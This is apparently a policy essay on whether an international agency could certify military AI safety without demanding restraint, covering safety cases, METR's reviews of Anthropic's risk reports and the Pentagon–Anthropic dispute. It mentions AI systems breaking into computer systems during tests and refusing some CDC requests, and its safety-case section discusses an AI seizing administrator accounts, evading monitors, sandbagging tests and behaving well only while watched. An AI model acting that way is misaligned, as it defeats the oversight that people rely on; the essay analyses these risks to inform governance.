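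A safety practice that also adds capability is the most favorable case for separating safety from restraint. If a practice adds 5 units of capability, v is −5 in the small model, and even generals who see no danger would adopt it and report it truthfully. An agency could collect honest reports on such practices without inspections.

Those reports might not reassure anybody, though. A rival that learns a country has made its military AI more reliable also learns that the AI is more useful in war. People also give more work to a system they trust. A ministry that wouldn't connect an erratic model to its air defences might connect a well-behaved one, and the riskier use would offset some of the safety gained in training. In Carlsmith's terms, a competitive developer would use a wider safety range to push its capability frontier further.

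People who want AI to slow down are therefore suspicious of these gains. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) wants American companies to work on safety "in ways that don't improve capabilities too much". A defence ministry choosing between two equally safe methods would instead prefer the one that improved capabilities more.

### Which safety methods could rivals share?

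A government that could suffer from its rival's accidents might want that rival to have good safety methods. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets.

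A method that makes AI dependable improves nearly everything a military does with it, whereas a lock on a bomb doesn't make the bomb more powerful. Suppose a country shares such a method with a rival, and this lowers the danger the country faces from the rival's AI by 12 units but adds 5 units to the rival's capability. If each unit of the rival's capability reduces the country's security by one unit, the country gains 7 units of security on balance. But if the rival had been holding back a system because it couldn't control it, the method would end that restraint. If the rival then gained 20 units of capability instead of 5, the country would lose 8 units of security on balance.

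Bucknall and colleagues assess whether cooperation in four areas would advance AI in general, help one rival more than another, expose secrets, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage.

| Area | Why rivals might share it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, or ways to check claims about AI | Confirming how much computing power a training run used makes no model better | Inspectors may learn about chips or security; a partner may build in a way to fake compliance |
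| Protocols and best practices | They mostly write down what all sides already know | Countries may steer the standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure, such as shared software and computers | Common tools let researchers in different countries build on one another's work | A partner may use it to advance its own AI or plant a hidden weakness |
| Evaluations, or tests of what models can do | American and British institutes have already tested models together | Tests for nuclear, chemical or biological dangers draw on secret knowledge |

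They judge verification and protocols to be easier than infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't rule out the harder two. This could be somewhat encouraging for an agency that issues safety certificates, because it would need agreed protocols and ways to check them. But the four areas don't include methods for training a model to be safe. The safety tax has been clearest in those methods, and they are also where it is hardest to help a rival with safety without helping its military.

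Researchers already share many of these methods. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, although most American work has no foreign co-authors. *SAVeR²* comes mainly from Zhejiang University and Chinese companies, and it used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the answers of Chinese models during training. Any defence ministry can read how the method works. Governments must still decide whether to share methods that their own militaries or leading companies keep secret, and those are most likely to give a rival something it lacks.

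## Would a military adopt these safety practices for its own benefit?

A defence ministry has little reason to lie about a safety practice that its own commanders want. The best argument for separating safety from restraint is therefore that militaries themselves want control, because a weapon that acts outside its orders is less useful to them.

### Control as part of a weapon's value

If an AI system fires at the wrong aircraft, it wastes a missile, gives away its position and may bring another country into the war. Even a successful strike can ruin a plan if it comes a day early. A commander gains nothing from a skilled system that isn't following orders, so controllability is a military requirement, like range and accuracy.

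*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, gives the example of a government that tells its forces to defend its territorial claims but not to start a war. A human captain can work out what that means when, say, a fishing boat rams a patrol vessel. An autonomous vessel follows its programming even if events have made it foolish to do so, so leaders who send one into a crisis limit their own options. AI has become much better at following broad instructions since 2021, but leaders still need a vessel that does what they would want.

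If this argument is right, many practices against loss of control have no net cost to the military that follows them.

### How testing can permit more autonomy

Suppose a commander values letting an air-defence system fire without approval at 5 units per engagement, because it stops more missiles, and values shooting down a friendly aircraft at minus 1,000. The commander gains on average if the system makes that mistake less than once in 200 engagements. Before testing, nobody knows the rate, so a prudent commander requires an officer to approve each shot. With no failures in n trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n. If the system completes 600 realistic trials without the mistake, the commander can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 200, and can let the system fire without approval.

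The trials take time, but they give the army a more useful weapon. They might also show that the system is reliable over open sea and unreliable near a civilian airport. The commander could then let it fire freely over the sea and keep the officer's oversight near the airport, instead of applying the stricter rule to both.

Experts from rival countries agree on many of these practices. In December 2024, after nearly two years of unofficial talks, American, Chinese, European and Indian experts completed a white paper on testing military AI. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) lists its 22 recommendations, most of which a careful buyer would follow anyway. The white paper recommends that militaries test AI in conditions close to real operations, test the whole system as well as its parts, keep testing it in service, and look for new hazards before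 using it somewhere new. It also recommends that they work out beforehand which catastrophic errors could happen and how to prevent them, especially in strategic command and control.

None of those practices limits how capable a system may be. A few of the experts' other recommendations require more of states, including publishing parts of their testing process and considering which practices could become binding. Their last recommendation involves restraint, even if brief, because it would have states with little experience of military AI follow the precautionary principle and treat it with "caution, pause, and review".

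The experts didn't speak for their governments. Their agreement is good evidence that specialists from rival countries can describe sound testing in the same terms, but weaker evidence that any military will accept the delay from testing.

### Rare disasters and daily delays

Testing works best on failures that happen fairly often. To be 95% confident that a system's rate of catastrophic error is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without such an error, all in conditions that resemble war. Even then, they could miss a system that behaved well only in tests.

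A military has to judge the likelihood of the worst failures without much data. Suppose an army loses 1 unit of effectiveness a day, or 365 a year, by using a safeguard that prevents a disaster in which it would lose a million. If the chance of disaster without the safeguard is 1 in 1,000 a year, the safeguard saves an average of 1,000 units a year and the army should keep it, but if the chance is 1 in 10,000, it saves an average of only 100 and the army should drop it.

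Experience would hardly help the army choose. Without the safeguard, it would have a 99.5 per cent chance of going five years without a disaster in the first case and a 99.95 per cent chance in the second. An officer who spends two years in a post would see the delay every day but almost certainly never the disaster. Sensible people could so come to resemble the sceptical military in the small model of misreporting.

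According to CNAS, militaries want equipment that works, and their bureaucracies have strong reasons to make sure it does. But CNAS adds that militaries arguably put safety second when they fear falling behind a rival, partly because accidents are routine in military life, even in training. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". The pressure to cut testing is greatest just before and during a war, and each side may hurry because it expects the other to.

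During the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. Germany would probably have fought better had it been more patient with them, but it rushed anyway. Showing that a practice would benefit a military therefore isn't enough to show that the military will adopt it.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

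Pete Hegseth, secretary of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), told senior officials and commanders in the American defence AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He expected military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future and concluded that "speed wins". The memo neither defines alignment nor estimates either risk.

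Hegseth wanted the newest AI models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Officials must track how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The unclassified text does not require them to track accidents or cases of systems acting outside their orders.

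In one sentence of the memo, Hegseth tells officials to "eliminate blockers" and then lists testing and certification alongside data sharing, contracting and hiring. He may have meant that they should remove whatever delays testing, or that testing itself delays the fielding of AI. Only the first meaning is compatible with the 22 practices. Under either meaning, testers who need 40 days to examine a new model will miss the 30-day target. Hegseth also tells officials who are unsure to go ahead, which is the opposite of the experts' last recommendation.

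The Decoder reports that the US Navy has since adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy. It also reports that daily users of the Pentagon's generative AI platform rose from 80,000 at launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, so a fault that testers miss can now reach far more people. In *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, Constantin (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer dismissed the warning. One official's reaction to one warning is weak evidence of how the whole department judges the risk, but it is consistent with the memo.

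The memo is still weaker evidence against separation than its wording suggests. Hegseth was writing to a large bureaucracy that he considered much too slow. An order to hurry might move it from too much caution to a reasonable amount, and parts of the military may keep testing as carefully as before.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The company's terms for military use ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 for a contract permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Only the restriction on autonomous warfare bears on loss of control.

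In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Amodei accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but thought today's AI was too unreliable for them and would endanger American troops and civilians. Amodei says the Pentagon didn't take up Anthropic's offer to work together on making AI more reliable. As far as Amodei knew, neither of Anthropic's two restrictions had slowed the military's use of Claude.

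The Pentagon objected mainly to letting a supplier decide. Fortune (2026) reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military didn't want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said Anthropic had wanted the military to call it in real time for permission to make an exception.

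On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about the results. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. It found that Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, and couldn't alter or shut down a model once the military had it, so the limits on its use existed only in the contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

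In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon had prepared to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

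Anthropic and the Pentagon both argued from military effectiveness. Anthropic warned that unreliable weapons endanger the troops who use them, while the Pentagon saw the same danger in over-restricted weapons. The Pentagon's worry has some basis, although the known case is civilian. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to arrange suitable access. So two parties can agree that control is part of a weapon's value and still disagree about whether a particular limit makes the weapon more valuable.

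The Pentagon said it didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement, yet it wouldn't sign a contract that ruled them out. These positions are consistent, because a military can follow a practice it finds useful and still want the freedom to drop it later. A safety certificate that bound a state for years would take away some of that freedom, so a military may be much less willing to commit to a practice than to follow it. The dispute is weaker evidence about limits the Pentagon might set for itself, because much of the disagreement was over a private company setting them.

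### Locks and explosives on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons provide a longer record of what militaries will give up for safety. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting weapons stationed in Europe with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming the weapon. The lock weighs little and doesn't change the weapon's explosive yield.

Some commanders still worried about delay. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that the locks wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. If Blair was right, an inspector could have confirmed that every missile had its lock without learning that the locks gave almost no protection. The Navy operated its missile submarines without comparable locks until the 1990s,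 partly because a submarine might survive an attack that killed everyone able to send it a code.

Making the explosives safer reduces performance more directly. A nuclear warhead contains ordinary explosive that squeezes the nuclear material to start the reaction. In 1966 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs broke up over Palomares, Spain, and in 1968 another crashed near Thule, Greenland. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but ordinary explosive in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. Weapon designers then turned to insensitive explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident.

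A panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell compared standard and insensitive explosives for Congress in 1990. The standard kind could detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needed more than 1,200. But the insensitive kind held only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a designer needed about one and a half times as much of it by weight to get the same energy.

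The United States accepted the extra weight in its aircraft bombs, for which crashes and fires are a particular danger. The Air Force also accepted it in the W87, a warhead for its large MX land-based missile. The Navy refused it in the W88, a warhead for the Trident II submarine missile, because heavier warheads would have meant a shorter range or fewer warheads per missile. The government used the standard kind of explosive again when it replaced the W88's ageing explosive in a programme that reached production in 2021.

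Trident II's warheads also sit around a rocket motor whose propellant can detonate. Drell's panel estimated that a safer propellant would shorten the missile's range by 100 to 150 nautical miles out of about 4,000, or less than 4 per cent. The Navy had chosen the more energetic propellant. The two services drew on the same weapon laboratories and both had reason to fear an accident, but weight and range mattered more on the submarine missile.

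Limits on AI can resemble either feature. Keeping an AI's connection to a weapon switched off is something like adding the lock, and safety training that weakens a model is something like using the heavier explosive. The comparison with the lock fails when a military wants a system because it can act without waiting for people. A warhead spends its life in storage or on alert, where a lock hardly interferes with it, and the lock doesn't weaken the explosion if the warhead is used. An AI system may make thousands of decisions a day. If it has to wait for an officer's approval while a rocket launcher drives away, it loses the speed that the army wanted it for, as if a lock reduced a bomb's yield. A service that wouldn't give up 4 per cent of a missile's range is unlikely to accept that easily.

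### Borrowed words and lower standards

American criteria from 1968 also require nuclear designers to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that people promoting AI for military use have borrowed the language of this safety tradition while lowering its standards. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

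In safety engineering, as they describe it, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then have to show that a system stays within that limit. They take the idea from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. He proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people, similar to the risks of routine living. He also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether it is acceptable.

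No comparable limit exists for AI. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and AI safety organisations have set looser limits of their own, citing a race with China. Khlaaf and West call this "safety revisionism". Terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its faults, still sound rigorous but no longer hold anyone to an agreed level of risk. For example, a ministry could approve a targeting system based on a safety case that reports its failure rate, without having decided what failure rate is acceptable.

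Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. A commander might reply that the choice is between the system and a tired officer, and that the one with fewer errors will save lives. That reply is fair for ordinary errors, which both make, but less convincing for a failure that no officer could cause, such as a thousand drones making the same mistake in the same minute.

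They also regard "existential" risks from AI as speculative and think that talk of them has helped to displace ordinary safety engineering. Someone who takes those risks seriously can still accept their point about standards, because an explicit limit matters most when the failure would be a rare catastrophe.

Khlaaf and West expect lower standards to weaken the United States against China, because adversaries could exploit the faults that poor testing misses. As in the argument from military value, safety would serve the military's own interest, but here the military fails to act on that interest. Its commanders may sincerely want reliable weapons and believe they have them, because the systems passed a safety assessment that was too weak to find the faults. A government in that position could report its safety practices honestly and still give its rivals far too much reassurance.

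## Can safety be judged without measuring and revealing capability?

An international agency could guard against weak assessments by asking each country why it believes a system is safe, as well as which practices it follows. Such an explanation usually takes the form of a safety case. A country that wants to keep its AI's capabilities secret would need to know how much the safety case reveals about them.

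### How a safety case is built

A developer starts by describing the system, its use and the outcomes that would be unacceptable, and states how unlikely each outcome must be. The developer then works through the ways the system could cause each outcome and argues, with evidence at each step, that all of them are unlikely enough. Reviewers can dispute the evidence or point out a way that the developer missed.

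Developers can make three main arguments that an AI system will not cause a loss of control. The first is that the system is unable to, for instance because it failed when testers told it to try. The second is that people or other software would notice an attempt and stop it. The third is that people can trust the system not to try, given how it was trained and how it behaves.

Real safety cases combine claims about capability, trust and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The first is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the skill to misbehave unnoticed. Others concern trust, including the claim that severe misalignment is very unlikely to run through everything a model does without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic is less confident about safeguards.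 It thinks it would probably contain catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about, but rates containment only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment were hidden and pervasive. The first limitation the report lists is that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

### An AI that guards a network

Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI system to protect its computer network. It fears that the system might take over the administrators' accounts, so that nobody could correct it or shut it down, and it will accept a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year. It estimates the risk as

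risk = t × a × f.

Here t is the chance that the system tries within the year, a is the chance that it has the skill to succeed, and f is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop an attempt that would otherwise succeed.

To estimate a, testers tell the system to take over a copy of the network. The system fails in all 150 attempts, so they estimate that a is at most about 2 per cent. They know little about the system's aims and put t at 20 per cent. They put f at 10 per cent. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500, and the ministry approves the system.

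A year later, an upgraded version succeeds in 120 of the 150 attempts, so a is 80 per cent. If nothing else changes, the risk is 1.6 per cent, about 1 in 60. But f would probably rise too, since a better hacker is better at evading monitors. If f rises to 30 per cent, the ministry must show that t is below about 0.4 per cent to stay within its limit, whereas 20 per cent was enough before. The old safety case therefore fails even if the safeguards and training are the same as last year's.

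The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why all three arguments depend on capability. The argument from inability is a claim about capability. The more the system can do, the stronger the safeguards must be and the more the ministry must be able to trust it. A more capable system may also recognise a test and behave well until it ends. It might fail the takeover test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so the argument from inability requires a little trust that the system tried to pass.

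The test result would also interest a rival, because a system that takes over a defended military network in 120 of 150 attempts could attack other people's networks. Leaving the number out of the certificate doesn't fully hide this capability. If the ministry used to argue that the system was safe because it couldn't take over a network, and now cites only safeguards and trust in the system, a rival can guess that the system has become more capable.

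The ministry could avoid measuring the system's skill by assuming the worst and setting a to 1. The original system, with t × f at 2 per cent, would then need safeguards and trust 20 times better to meet the same limit. Meeting it is easy for some uses. A system that transcribes old documents on a computer with no outside connection is about as safe with a brilliant model as with a mediocre one. But a system that guards a live network can't be cut off from it, so the ministry might have to take away most of the system's authority to meet the limit. A state can therefore often keep its capability secret in a safety case, but it must accept tighter restrictions on the system than an honest measurement would require.

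### METR's review of the misalignment claim

In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from very low to low, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the new rating was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

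They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In terms of the network example, they accepted the total because they thought a was small, but they doubted Anthropic's figures for t and f.

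METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that the model couldn't do such research in key fields, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that anyone had automated one of those fields.

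That support weakens as models improve, and it is also getting harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, which means models score so near the top that the tests no longer show how much better one model is than another. A developer can't argue convincingly that a model is unable to do something when the developer's tests have stopped finding things the model can't do.

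### Did Anthropic understate its acceleration?

METR's next review dealt with the speed of Anthropic's research. Under the company's safety policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated once Anthropic observes or expects a rate twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have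 been more informative than "less than two".

METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

Brinsa describes a reply on X in which Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with much of the assessment. He accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research, but found it hard to say exactly how much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, compared METR's findings with the policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had just told investors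 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had done so, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

An understatement doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead. A factor of 1.97 is below two, and a writer who believed the central estimate could have chosen the public wording in good faith. The measurement is also very uncertain. METR's main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores gave a factor of about 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Still, Anthropic's public wording left out the company's own written doubt about the number at which its policy would apply.

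Other errors in Anthropic's reporting look like ordinary mistakes. In the February report, the company counted a missing survey answer as negative. In August it disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had had an unnoticed gap for eleven months. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests, and reported three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Staff found that set while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

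These errors all made Anthropic look a little safer than it was. Wishful thinking could explain that, or errors in the other direction may get less attention. Either way, a country could misreport its safety without anyone deciding to lie, and a penalty for lying wouldn't prevent that.

### What did Anthropic redact?

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test scores, staff surveys, and figures on staffing and training compute, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. The report gives METR's overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

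McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. For someone worried about a race between laboratories, that second concern is also a safety reason to withhold the details. METR reported McCandlish's explanation without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

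Earlier reviews lost much less to redaction. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review of misalignment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, apart from the omissions the report points out, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The heavy redactions came when the subject was how fast capability was growing, and why. The comparison is rough because the October reviewers had seen far less secret material. But it fits the network example, in which the most useful evidence for a safety case is also the evidence a competitor would most want.

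Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish their evidence, not just their conclusions. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Many of the companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can judge which evaluators are good, and a company gains less by hiring a friendly one.

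### When the developer is a military

The public knows about the two wordings of Anthropic's estimate because an outside organisation read both and was free to describe the difference. A defence ministry's report would stay private, its reviewers would probably work for the same government, and a rival would receive their conclusion without the evidence. Anthropic also had to describe its progress to investors under laws against misleading statements, whereas a ministry has no investors to report to.

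Secrecy needn't make the review worse. Officials with the right clearances could try the unreleased models, which METR didn't do, and a ministry has no commercial reason to hide results from its own inspectors. The country might then understand its AI better than METR understood Anthropic's, but its rivals couldn't know whether it did.

Uncertain measurements also give countries room to avoid safeguards. Suppose a treaty requires extra safeguards once AI doubles the pace of a country's research, and its ministry's analysts can defend several methods, which give factors between 1.1 and 2.9. The ministry reports 1.4 and names its method. It has told no lie that an inspector could catch, so q is close to zero in the small model of misreporting. Only a country that gained from the safeguards on balance would have a reason to choose a method that triggers them.

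An inspection that answered only yes or no would protect a ministry's secrets, and Coe and Vaynman showed that this kind of inspection would always permit a deal. It works well for a question such as whether a missile has a lock, but whether a safety case is good enough is a matter of judgement, and a yes can leave out important caveats. If an agency had passed on only the answer from METR's October review, other governments would have learned that the risk was low, but not that the evidence was poor or that the answer depended on the models staying weak.

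### Westover's case against pacing by safety cases

Some people want safety cases to set the pace of AI development. A company would have to convince outside auditors that its model won't cause harm or escape human control. If it failed, it would have to halt development until it had addressed their concerns. Westover argued against this in a November 2026 essay for the AI Futures Project.

Part of the argument would hold even if auditors had a test that could always identify a dangerous deployment. A company might never use a dangerous model but still invent methods that a foreign state steals and uses. Waiting until danger is close is also risky. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. Other countries would have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, and too little time to negotiate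 once danger was close. If a model can be stopped for behaving badly in a test, its developer also has less reason to run tests that might elicit such behaviour.

The magic box doesn't exist, and Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement without settled principles. The evidence that a model is dangerous would seldom be strong, even when the danger was high, and there would be heavy pressure to continue. Westover therefore expects auditors to approve dangerous models, so that companies carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Judging without settled principles could also favour some companies over others, or stop development for too long and let an adversary get ahead.

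Westover would still use risk assessment to help decide how fast AI should advance, but wouldn't wait for it to mature. In the meantime, Westover thinks the United States should impose limits that don't depend on anyone's opinion of a particular model. These include a six-month wait before a new model may help with AI research, a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for that research, and a cap on the computing power the research receives.

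### Should limits follow assessed risk?

Amodei wants restrictions to depend much more on the danger assessors find. Under the proposals, as Lifland quotes them, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would also test the models. The government could block any release, internal use or further training that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

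The reasoning is that a halt has drawbacks too. Besides worrying about authoritarian states, Amodei expects great benefits from AI and believes that people can build it safely. A limit based on assessed risk would stop dangerous models and allow safe ones. A military would lose capability only where the assessors found a danger, and in those cases the ministry has some reason of its own to want the limit.

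Lifland shares many of Westover's doubts and would rather cap the computing power for AI research. He expects any procedure to produce contested judgements, given the state of the science. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. Amodei doesn't rely on assessments alone, since the same proposals include the waiting period. The disagreement is mostly over which kind of limit to rely on most.

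METR's October review offers a test of Westover's prediction. It supports opposite decisions depending on who has the burden of proof. If auditors must find a safety case convincing before development continues, a report that is "far from adequate" fails, and Anthropic would have had to stop. If the government must show that the risk is unacceptable, Anthropic can continue, because METR's best guess is that the risk is low. Amodei's wording, at least as Lifland quotes it, is closer to the second rule.

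Westover expects commercial pressure to push in that direction, and some evidence supports this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists, among the complaints against the company, that it dropped its promise to stop on its own. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. However, METR published severe criticism of a company that could have vetoed it, which a captured auditor would not do. But METR had no power to stop anything, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would press much harder on an auditor that did. A government at war would press harder still.

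The comparison with the cliff also has some support. METR needed 11 weeks to study Anthropic's acceleration. At twice its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it once made in 22 weeks. Amodei describes the same mismatch in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello. If institutions are that slow, it is hard to rely on a plan that needs them to recognise danger and act in time.

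Fixed limits also require judgement. Somebody has to choose six months over three, or January 2026 over June, and no settled science supports those choices any better than it supports a verdict on a safety case. But people make the choice once and in public, before a particular model and its expected profits are at stake. However, a fixed limit holds back harmless models along with dangerous ones. A ministry with good evidence that its system was safe would still have to wait, and would see no safety benefit in doing so.

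An agency that certifies safety without asking for restraint can't easily follow Westover's advice to cap computing power, because it promised not to impose such limits. If it relies on safety cases instead, it has to ask how capable each system is, or make countries assume the worst about capability and accept tighter limits on use.

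## Which kinds of certificate would weaken the motive to misreport?

A government has reason to report a safety practice honestly when its expected loss from being caught lying is at least as large as the net burden of the practice. An agency can therefore encourage honesty by asking for less burdensome practices or by making false reports easier to catch. In autumn 2026, companies, governments and forecasters announced several schemes, mostly for commercial AI, that an agency could borrow from. A defence ministry would have to adapt them so that no foreign inspector saw its systems.

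### Certificates of process

A certificate of process confirms that a developer has people and procedures for finding problems. One possible model is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its term for all AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and an independent board committee oversees all three layers. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*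 (Basu, 2026) calls it deliberately light-touch and sums up part of its message as "police yourselves".

None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how soon a company may use it. The company pays for them in salaries and audit fees, and it recovers some of that money if it finds faults early. In the small model of misreporting, v is low and may well be below s, so a developer has little reason to lie about having the four layers.

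One clause covers a result as well as a process. It makes companies responsible for keeping their models from breaking into computer systems or using them in unintended ways, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If a model kept breaking into other people's systems, its developer might have to cut its internet access or stop using it for a while. A company that took the clause seriously could therefore end up restraining capability, but none of the layers requires it to stop using a model it can't fix.

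A defence ministry could accept nearly all of this without admitting foreign inspectors. Its testing office could do the internal checks, cleared auditors from another part of the government could do the external ones, and a legislative committee could replace the board. The international agency would see the rules and the auditors' signed conclusions.

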